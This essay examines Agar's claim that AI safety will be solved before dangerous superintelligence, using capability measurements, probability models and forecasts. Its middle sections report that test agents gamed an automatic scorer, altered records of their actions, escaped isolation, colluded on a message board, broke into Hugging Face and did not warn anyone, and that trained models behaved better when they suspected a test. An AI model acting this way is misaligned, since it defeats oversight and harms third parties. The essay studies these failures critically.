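Judging by the record of mathematics, an unsolved problem used to have only one chance in nine of being solved within twenty years. The odds are now far better for any problem whose answer a computer can check. The record also supports Agar's claim that delaying AI research would delay a solution to the safety problem, since mathematicians without the latest models would presumably have solved fewer of Bloom's 68 problems.

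It seems more useful to divide the control problem into parts than to argue about which of these problems it resembles most. Stopping a chatbot from insulting its users is like improving a battery, since the fault is obvious and developers can quickly try again. Keeping a capable system from getting round its restrictions is more like computer security, while proving that a neural network has some property is mathematics. Finding a bad goal that remains after every attempt to remove it looks most like the problem of cancer.

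A full solution needs all of these parts, so it can't arrive before the slowest one is finished. Similarly, in McNerney and colleagues' model, the most interconnected part limits how fast a technology improves. If we can't detect hidden goals in AI systems, rapid progress on chatbots' behavior, or even on theorems, gives us little reason to expect a full solution soon.

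## Testing the prediction that early AI systems can be corrected

Agar answers the worry about hidden goals by predicting that early AI systems will be so bad at acting on their goals that people will see what is wrong with them and correct it. Nobody could test this prediction in 2016, because hardly any AI systems acted on their own. Developers now run thousands of such systems, called agents, and in July 2026 hundreds of them broke into another company's computers.

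### From clumsy to sophisticated agents

Agar starts from Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Thinking several moves ahead in chess is hard for people but has been surprisingly easy for computers, while things people do without effort have been very hard for them. One example is the Coffee Test, which requires a robot to enter an ordinary American house, find the coffee machine, the coffee and the right buttons, and make coffee.

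Agar thinks evolution explains the difference. Animals developed the ability to represent the world because it helped them act. Even a single-celled organism detects sugar in order to eat it. Computers have no such history. Their users have always supplied the purposes, so a spreadsheet can work without any representation of what it is for.

Agar's main example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't plan a trip there. In a sense it knew more than its opponents, but after the game they went on with their lives and Watson was switched off. Agar calls such a system a clumsy agent, as opposed to a sophisticated agent, which is good at forming plans about the world and carrying them out.

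Agar expects agents to become sophisticated gradually, which would give people time to correct them. Suppose a system for cancer research forms the goal of giving people cancer. To succeed, it would have to understand both the disease and how people would react to a computer that suddenly recommends tobacco and sunbeds. Agar admits that a clumsy system might kill its operator by cutting off the oxygen to her room. But to start a nuclear war, it would have to outwit the people who control the weapons. Long before then, he thinks, programmers would have noticed its bad behaviour and corrected it, much as parents correct a child. He also expects that as agents become more capable, they will restrain the occasional rogue among them, the way human communities do.

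This story makes five predictions that we can check:

1. The ability to act will lag behind knowledge and improve gradually.
2. People will notice harmful acts while the damage is still small.
3. Programmers will be able to correct the faults they notice.
4. AI systems will restrain other AI systems that go wrong.
5. Developers will get repeated chances, and will use them to make lasting repairs.

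### Does the ability to act lag behind knowledge?

Agar treats making coffee and planning a trip as examples of the same ability, but they have turned out to be quite different. An agent that works through a computer can write software, send messages and book flights without hands. Even if robots remain bad at kitchen tasks for decades, that won't make such an agent any safer. Agar's argument therefore depends on AI lagging in its ability to make plans and carry them out.

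The most widely used measurements of this come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which introduced them in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, then gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system's *50 per cent time horizon* is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the system can do, and the system usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

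To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the system's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in late 2024, and GPT-5 reached about 3 hours in August 2025. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which is 180 times GPT-4's figure from about three years earlier.

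Agar was right that AI systems would gain knowledge before agency, and that agency would come step by step. GPT-3.5 could discuss almost any subject but could hardly finish a task that takes a person a minute, so it was a clumsy agent in his sense. But the steps have come quickly, and he gave no reason to expect enough time between them for people to learn how to correct each generation.

The figures are less precise than they look. Lee reports that METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks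 taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but the growth since o1 lies outside that range.

A more basic complaint is that succeeding half the time is a low standard. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that the main weakness of these systems is unreliability, which a 50 per cent horizon doesn't address. If β in the formula were 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 80 per cent of the time on 4-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. An employer would rightly find this disappointing, but unreliability is less reassuring about harm, because an agent that can try again doesn't need to be reliable. If it makes ten independent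 attempts, each with an even chance of success, at least one will succeed 99.9 per cent of the time.

The best evidence that agents are still clumsy comes from ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents there handle much shorter tasks than the forecasts based on METR's chart imply. He also finds that the length of real work tasks that agents at OpenAI can complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

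METR's own update in November supports this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but are weaker at work that takes judgement. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

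Agents have become fairly sophisticated at tasks with a checkable result but remain clumsy at tasks that need judgement. Agar expects us to be safe from clumsy agents because they carry out their plans badly, but an agent with poor judgement may still carry out a foolish plan well.

### Do people notice harmful acts early?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and it had reduced some of their usual safeguards for the test. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They found one another, set up a message board, and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

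OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

The trouble had begun about two months earlier, in May, according to SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026), an account of a talk by two OpenAI employees, and Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

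| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service |
| Late May | Agents gain access to the internet |
| 26 June | A model gains administrator's powers over the service |
| 4–6 July | Agents take over the service, and OpenAI then rebuilds it and closes the message board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
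| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19 July | A separate attack by the agents on OpenAI's own systems ends |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face |

People noticed some of the agents' acts sooner than others. Hugging Face stopped the break-in after about two days, as Agar would expect. But agents had been communicating for about two months, and had been able to reach the internet for more than a month, before OpenAI rebuilt the service. These were the small early faults that programmers were supposed to catch. OpenAI also didn't tell the public that its own models were responsible until 21 July. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that Hugging Face had announced the breach the week before, and that people had spent days speculating about an "external AI agent".

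The agents were capable enough to break into a company but understood their own situation poorly. Within hours of setting up the new board, they had a way to produce the answers that the test asked for. They didn't submit those answers, because they believed the scorer would check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. If so, the agents attacked Hugging Face to get round a check that didn't exist.

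Agar could take some comfort from the agents' openness. They wrote out their reasoning, often saying that they were going beyond their task, and investigators could read it afterwards. But METR also found that at least 20 per cent of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions, and that about 7 per cent did so. The alterations METR found were small trials that left visible traces, and in every case it saw, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out having missed larger alterations, because skilful ones are hard to detect.

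METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so its researchers relied heavily on AI systems to read them, though they describe these systems as often unreliable. The reading used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Agar imagines an operator who sees a machine misbehaving, but nobody can watch this many agents.

### Can programmers correct what they notice?

Since today's agents run on neural networks, with no offending lines of code to rewrite, developers correct them mainly through further training.

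Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI published an experiment of this kind in September 2025. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information the user would want. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of principles against such behaviour before acting. In tests unlike the situations used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from about 9 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

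This result supports Agar. People noticed a fault and made it about thirty times rarer without having to understand every part of the network. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the training made such remarks more common. The models acted covertly less often when the researchers strengthened this suspicion and more often when they weakened it, so the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

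Suppose the trained model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. If its overall rate of covert action is 0.4 per cent, its rate when it doesn't suspect a test is 4 per cent, ten times the measured figure. That might still be an improvement on the original model, but the problem would be far from solved. Nobody knows the real numbers, and finding them would take tests that models can't recognise.

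The agents that attacked Hugging Face misbehaved even though they knew they were in a test. They were trying to satisfy the scorer they imagined, and they took care over whatever they thought it would check. A model that behaves well when it expects to be checked for deception may behave quite differently when it expects to be checked only for a right answer.

To correct a fault reliably, developers also need to know what caused it. The Decoder lists questions that METR thinks investigators should ask after an incident, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address its causes. METR's investigation at OpenAI didn't cover either question. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they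 are right, developers have to change what agents are inclined to do, and stronger barriers will at best delay further incidents.

Agar also expects AI systems to help programmers make corrections, and METR's finding about AI-designed tests matters most for this prediction. AI can already settle some open mathematical problems because a computer can check the proofs. But designing a good test of another system's behaviour requires judgement about what might go wrong, and the models METR tried were not yet useful for that.

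### Do AI systems restrain one another?

In Agar's picture, a community of agents keeps its rogue members in check. The July attack accidentally tested this idea, with bad results. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board took part in the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began and were still active during it, METR found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in.

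They did so although many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR attributes this partly to a general inclination to help their "peers" and partly to a belief that research into cheating would be useful to all of them. SC Media quotes one agent's reasoning: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents also developed rules for stopping or vetoing one another's work, but they used these rules to avoid getting in each other's way. Some agents pressed others to sacrifice their own chances at the test for the group. The agents mostly influenced one another towards joining in.

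*The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned guide based on METR's data, counts at least twenty agents that asked themselves whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had even a 1 per cent chance of warning somebody, the chance that none of them would do so would have been about one in 170,000. The agents were not independent, since they read the same messages and many ran on the same model. But their lack of independence is also a problem for Agar's argument. Near-copies with the same training and incentives offer much less protection than their number suggests, because whatever makes one go wrong is likely to affect the others.

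Agar might say that he had in mind a more varied community of agents, trained by different people for different purposes. We can learn little about such a community from the July incident. Later events also support his view to some extent. METR's researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to search the transcripts for misconduct. According to ITPro, OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its models to help it strengthen its defences. AI systems can therefore help to catch other AI systems when people give them that job and check their work. Agents are much less likely to take on the job unasked, particularly when they stand to gain from the misconduct.

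### Do repairs last?

Agar thinks we are likely to get "plenty of opportunities for do overs." OpenAI had one after the takeover of 4–6 July. It worked with the supplier of the affected software to fix the weaknesses, rebuilt the service and cut the agents off from their message board. By 8 July the agents had made another message board on the same service by a different method, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

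The July repairs fixed the barriers around the agents, but the agents still had impossible tasks and a strong tendency to keep trying. As with Bostrom's smile-making machine, closing one loophole did not change the goal. OpenAI caught its agents misbehaving early, as Agar predicted, but it had only two days to learn from this before they started again.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced stricter controls on this kind of testing while it repaired the flaws, and it later paused some training. These changes were larger than those it made in early July. It is harder to say whether they address the agents' inclinations, because nobody outside the company has established what caused those inclinations.

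The number of chances also depends on how fast new models appear. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, another AI developer, and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026. METR expects a full investigation of a serious incident to take weeks or months, so a company working at this speed could train a successor before anyone knew what was wrong with the last model. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round of faster progress leaves less time to check a model before it helps to build the next one. Agar's comparison with parents is misleading here because parents don't face this time pressure.

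### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that correcting small failures might make matters worse. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse and let her break an ankle now.

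Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

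*Conclusion:* We should not provide safety measures for AI.

Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle and invite anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. It clearly applies to Agar, whose programmers repeatedly correct clumsy early systems. If the argument is right, each correction leads people to trust later systems with more, so the first disaster that nobody prevents will come from a more powerful system.

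The first premise assumes more than it seems to. If the chance of disaster stays at 1 per cent a year for ever, disaster is practically certain in the end. But if the chance is 10 per cent in the first year and safety work then cuts it by a fifth every year, the chance that a disaster ever happens is only about 40 per cent. Disaster is therefore avoidable even if no single year is perfectly safe, as long as the yearly risk keeps falling fast enough.

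A falling chance of failure isn't enough if the damage from a failure grows even faster. If the damage doubles every year while the chance falls by a fifth, the expected harm grows by 60% a year, since 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Cappelen and colleagues likewise say that safety must improve faster than danger grows. Damage measured in lives can't double forever, because a failure can't kill more people than there are. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if there is a maximum, their argument applies only until a failure could reach it.

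They use "optimism" for the view that safety will win this race, and they give several reasons to doubt it. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices. Getting closer to perfect safety also takes ever finer control, like hitting a shrinking bullseye, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. More capable AI might help with safety, but it could also do more harm, and if safety and the capacity for harm are closely matched, a temporary lapse in safety will eventually let the harm through. These are good reasons not to assume that safety will keep pace, but they don't show that failure is certain. A reader who thinks optimism has a reasonable chance of being right can already reject the first premise.

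Another reply is to limit the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the same human weaknesses affect such measures, and that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it. But they concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to a rock face, for example, would help a climber up and give her something to grab as she fell. The ability to cut off an agent's access might also do both, provided that it still works on more capable agents.

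They also consider the reply that we learn from failures, and answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. Yet their argument seems to depend on some learning. An early disaster spares us a later one only if it leads people to stop or to do better. Otherwise it is an extra disaster, and we should prevent it. If people do learn from failures, they can also learn from failures far smaller than 10,000 deaths, so nobody has to let a disaster happen to get the warning. The Hugging Face attack, from which no deaths are known, led a company to pause training.

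These replies don't answer a narrower version of the argument, which is a serious difficulty for Agar. Programmers correct the faults they can see. Suppose a hundred faults could eventually cause a disaster, and testing reveals ninety of them. Once those are corrected, the system looks much safer and is somewhat safer, but testing doesn't reveal the ten faults that remain. If the clean record then persuades people to give the system more power, those ten faults could do more harm. This can happen without any system plotting. Developers can guard against it by granting new powers only when their tests can find the faults that would matter at that level of power, but a record of successful corrections doesn't show that the tests can do this.

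### From present systems to a superintelligence

Agar claims that the route to a friendly superintelligence passes through systems we can easily correct. If we struggle to correct present systems, that route is harder than he thought. Success in correcting them would support his claim less directly, because it would teach us how to deal with systems we can still outwit, and by definition we can't outwit a superintelligence.

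The July incident is also weak evidence about agents in ordinary use. OpenAI had asked the agents involved to look for security weaknesses, had reduced their safeguards, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Few customers would do all of that at once. The incident is better evidence for Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. The agents' goal was a passing mark, and they sought access to other computers, control over their records and help from other agents because these seemed useful for getting it. Bostrom had to illustrate his thesis with imaginary machines. There is now a real case, although the agents had no plan to harm people.

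More successes would strengthen Agar's case if they showed that a method of correction keeps working across generations of models. For example, developers might use one method on several generations and find that each misbehaves less than the last in situations it can't tell from real use. Their tests might also keep finding hidden bad goals that outside investigators had deliberately given some models, even as the models became more capable. Together, these results would give us some reason to expect the method to work on the next generation, but much less reason to expect it to work on a system far beyond all of them, because the method might not fail until the system understands the tests better than its testers do.

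Agar's programmers also need to know how sophisticated an agent is before they decide how far to trust it. METR has had to add much longer tasks to its test suite because the old ones had become too easy, and people often disagree about what counts as success on open-ended work. If developers can't tell when a system has stopped being clumsy, they won't know when they are losing the chance to correct it.

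## Estimating whether a solution will arrive in time

Agar's conclusion holds only if the control problem is solved before an unfriendly superintelligence arrives, because a later solution would be useless. He never argues separately that the solution will come first. He expects progress in AI to bring the solution, but if that progress also brings the danger, either could come first.

His only support for the order he needs is his prediction that clumsy agents will come before sophisticated ones. If he is right, programmers would have some time to work before anything terrible could happen, but not necessarily enough. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, evidently doesn't take the order for granted. In September 2026, he called for slower gains in capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up", in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*.

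### A race between two rates

A simple formula shows what the missing premise requires. The numbers used here are illustrations, not estimates. Let "the danger" mean the first superintelligence that would be disastrous if nobody had solved the control problem by then. Suppose the problem is solvable with probability *q*, and that a solution, if one is possible, arrives at a constant rate *s* a year. Suppose also that the danger arrives at a constant rate *d* a year. A rate of 0.1 means that an event that hasn't happened yet has roughly a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next year, and that the average wait for it is ten years.

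If the problem is solvable, the first of the two events arrives at the combined rate *s* + *d*, and the chance that it is the solution is *s*/(*s* + *d*). The overall chance that the solution comes first is therefore *q* × *s*/(*s* + *d*). If the problem is certainly solvable (*q* = 1), a solution takes ten years on average (*s* = 0.1) and *d* is 0.2, the chance is one in three, so the solution probably comes too late.

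Agar's fifth premise says that the remaining risk is very small, which under this formula requires *q* to be close to 1 and *s* to be much larger than *d*. For the solution to come first 99 times in 100, *s* must be 99 times as large as *d*, even if *q* is 1. If *q* is 0.9, the chance can't exceed 90 per cent however fast people work. The formula overstates the risk in one respect, because it assumes that the danger eventually arrives unless somebody solves the problem first. Someone who thinks that people may never build such a system, or that most superintelligences would be harmless, should estimate a lower risk than the formula gives.

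We can also use the formula to estimate how much clumsy agents would help. Suppose they give us five years in which the danger can't arrive, after which the rates are as before. The chance of a solution within those five years is 39 per cent. If none comes, the chance that a solution will arrive before the danger is one in three, as before. Overall, the solution comes first 60 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as without the extra five years.

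But Agar also says it is not surprising that we can't solve the control problem before building relatively sophisticated agents. If so, part of the work has to wait until the systems are already becoming dangerous, and the danger may get a head start on the solution. If the danger can arrive at any time but nobody can find the solution for the first five years, the solution comes first only 12 per cent of the time. Agar's argument therefore requires a lasting stage in which agents are sophisticated enough to teach us how to control a superintelligence but still too clumsy to do great harm.

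The formula treats the two rates as independent, but they may not be if safety and capabilities are strongly coupled. Slowing AI improves the odds only if it lowers *d* by a larger proportion than *s*.

### What years without a solution tell us

Failure to solve a problem is some evidence that it can't be solved. Suppose someone thinks the control problem has an 80 per cent chance of being solvable and that, if it is, a solution will arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year. Out of a hundred possible worlds that fit these beliefs, the problem is solvable in 80, but about 29 of those will still have no solution after ten years. Neither will the 20 worlds where it is unsolvable. So if ten years pass without a solution, 49 possible worlds remain, and the problem is solvable in 29 of them, which lowers the chance that it is solvable to about 60 per cent. After twenty years without a solution, the chance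 is about 35 per cent.

The same evidence should lower our estimate of the rate. If we first thought that rates of 0.1 and 0.02 per year were equally likely, ten years of failure would make the lower rate more than twice as likely as the higher one.

More than twelve years have passed since Bostrom's book, but for this calculation it makes more sense to measure how much work people have done than how much time has passed. Years of failure count only if people were working on the problem and would have recognised a solution, and in 2014 very few people worked on it full time. The calculation also treats a year of excellent partial progress the same as a wasted year, because *s* is the chance of a complete solution.

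### Problems of unknown difficulty

The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt measures work this way in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He considers problems that need solving only once and whose difficulty we can't estimate even to within a factor of ten. His examples include building an economic fusion reactor, settling Goldbach's conjecture and writing a concrete description of our values.

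He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty *D*, and that people solve it once the total work on it reaches *D*. We don't know *D*, so we spread our belief over a wide range. As a rough test of our ignorance, he suggests that we should put no more than 30 per cent of our probability on any tenfold range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 researcher-years. For simplicity, he then spreads the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which makes every doubling of the total work equally likely to bring success. If the problem could take as little work as *x* or as much as *y*, the chance that people have solved it after doing *z* is ln(*z*/*x*)/ln(*y*/*x*).

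Suppose we think the control problem needs between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years, with a 25 per cent probability for each of the four factors of ten in that range. If people have already spent 10,000 researcher-years without success, the problem must need between 10,000 and 10 million. The chance that another 10,000 will be enough is ln 2/ln 1,000, or about 10 per cent. For an even chance of success, the total would have to reach about 316,000 researcher-years.

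The upper limit is a guess, but the answer isn't very sensitive to it. With a limit of 1 million researcher-years, doubling the total gives a 15 per cent chance of solving the problem, and with 100 million it gives 7.5 per cent. Cotton-Barratt also considers the Pareto distribution, under which the value of one more researcher-year is again inversely proportional to the total already spent.

The chance of success within a given number of years depends on how fast the field grows. A steady 1,000 researchers would take ten years to double a total of 10,000 researcher-years, and so would have a 10 per cent chance of success in that time. If the total doubled every two years instead, the chance over ten years would be about 50 per cent. If AI systems could add the equivalent of a million researcher-years, the chance would be about two in three.

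That last figure is the best quantitative case for Agar's optimism, but it has two problems. First, AI systems that can do so much safety research can presumably do as much research on capabilities, which would bring the danger closer too. Second, some work is hard to divide among researchers. If a solution needs a long chain of ideas, each of which depends on the one before, even a million researchers have to work through them in order. Cotton-Barratt makes a related point about jobs that combine a task of unknown difficulty with a predictable one. If any solution would take two years to test, nobody can have a tested solution in one year.

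The model also assumes that the problem is solvable. When a reader asked about learning a spell from *Harry Potter*, Cotton-Barratt suggested estimating the chance that the task is possible and multiplying the model's result by it. Using the 60 per cent from the earlier example, doubling the work on the control problem would have a 6 per cent chance of solving it.

### From easy to impossible

People who work on alignment know more about its difficulty than this model assumes, though they disagree about it. In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a range of how hard alignment might be, from very easy to impossible. He compared points on the range to other projects, such as building a working steam engine or settling P versus NP, an open question in computer science.

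*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turns this range into a scale. Each level corresponds to a method that would be enough to align transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly), usually combined with the methods above it in the table.

| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary development, as long as nobody gives the system plainly bad goals |
| 2 | Careful training on human feedback |
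| 3 | Training on feedback from AI systems as well |
| 4 | Using AI to help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided |
| 5 | Improving that supervision with research done by AI |
| 6 | Looking inside the systems for signs of deception |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems apply what they have learned to new situations |
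| 9 | Replacing deep learning, the training of large neural networks, with something else |
| 10 | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The scale has two important thresholds. From level 4 up, good behaviour is no longer enough to show that a system is aligned, because the system may have learned to tell its human judges what they want to hear. From level 8 up, systems become so capable so suddenly that nobody can safely experiment on them.

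Agar's programmers, who notice bad behaviour and correct it, would succeed at levels 1 to 3. Some version of his gradual approach might work up to level 7, since people could still learn from earlier systems. At levels 8 and 9 it would fail even though a solution exists. His premise about timing therefore depends on the problem's level, which nobody yet knows.

The estimate also depends on what counts as aligning a system "well enough". One standard requires a method that keeps working however intelligent the system becomes. A lower standard requires a method that works on a system just capable enough to reduce the remaining danger, for instance by doing alignment research or strengthening computer security. According to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, the researcher Jan Leike and his colleagues think that nobody knows a method that meets the first standard, and that meeting the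 second is enough. If they are right, only the lower standard has to be met in time, and that could happen much sooner.

Whether safety research helps may depend on where the problem falls on the scale. A method that falls short of what is needed may still make a system look aligned and make it more useful to customers. Training on human feedback, for example, made chatbots more useful. If the problem is at level 2, such work brings the solution closer, which raises *s*. If it is at level 8, the same work may mostly hide faults and speed up the arrival of more powerful systems, which raises *d*.

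In 2023, *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* put both the methods in use and those the best models needed between levels 2 and 3, but warned that later models might need more. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, takes a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, are more pessimistic. They expect human extinction if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods (*The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). This claim is about what would happen without a solution, so it doesn't put alignment at level 10.

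### What researchers and forecasters expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The survey described the alignment problem and asked how hard it was compared with other problems in AI. About 57 per cent answered "harder" or "much harder". This is some evidence against level 1, but the question didn't define a solution or ask when one would come, and a problem harder than most others in its field could still be solved within five years.

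AI Impacts published the next edition in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the researchers had answered in December 2024, so their answers were about 21 months old. About 10 per cent of those invited replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names.

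We learn more from the survey about *d* than about *s*. The researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the two are so far apart. If we treat each date as the median arrival time of a constant-rate process, the first implies a rate of about 0.04 a year and the second about 0.009. If *s* is 0.1, a value chosen only for comparison, and the problem is solvable, the solution comes first 72 per cent of the time with the earlier date and 91 per cent with the later one.

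Other forecasters expect much less time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Someone who gave an even chance of dangerous superintelligence within a year would put *d* at about 0.7, and the solution would come first only 13 per cent of the time. So two people who agree about how fast safety research is going can still disagree about whether Agar is right. None of these forecasts is specifically about an *unfriendly* superintelligence, so they overstate *d* for anyone who expects most such systems to be harmless.

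In April 2022, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 10 per cent chance that people would consider the control problem solved before the first AGI, according to *AI safety and timelines*, an essay written for a contest on the site. A solution could involve giving AI systems the right goals or using another method, such as limiting what they can do. Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved*, a similar question about "weak" AGI, which has a lower bar, shows a median of 1 per cent and a mean of 4.5 per cent among 212 forecasters.

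The 2022 question is stricter than Agar's argument requires, so these figures are not as bad for him as they look. A solution that arrives after AGI but before superintelligence counts as a failure on that question, though it would be in time for him. How much this matters depends on the length of that gap, for which the forecasters' median in 2022 was about six months. A later forecast, in Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, was 32.3 months, though it may be longer partly because it starts from weak AGI. If *s* is 0.1, a six-month gap adds only a 5 per cent chance of a solution, while a 32-month gap adds about 24 per cent.

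The same forecasters also didn't think survival depended on such a solution. In April 2022 they gave a 59 per cent chance that creating a superintelligence would turn out well. By the essay's calculation, their other answers implied only about a 4 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or near-extinction this century. Since they gave only a 10 per cent chance of a solution before AGI, they must have expected many good outcomes without one. They may have thought that people would solve the problem between AGI and superintelligence, or that a series of imperfect safeguards would keep the risk tolerable.

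The median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. Respondents are guessing about something that has never happened, and small changes in wording can move their answers. Still, it is hard to find a group of experts whose typical answer is as low as Agar's "very improbable".

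Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback, is more worried than most of them. He expects that within a year or two AI will start automating AI research and bring much faster gains in capability (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He also reports that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. He therefore expects *d* to rise soon and sees no comparable reason to expect *s* to rise. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he hopes they will be more careful.

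### OpenAI's four-year target

In July 2023 OpenAI set itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning a superintelligence. It formed a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use many copies of it to do the rest. OpenAI's definition of a solution included evidence and arguments that would convince experts in machine learning and safety, a standard closer to assurance than to tolerable risk.

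The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The target's first setback came from losing the people who led the work the company's forecast depended on, and had little to do with how hard alignment is.

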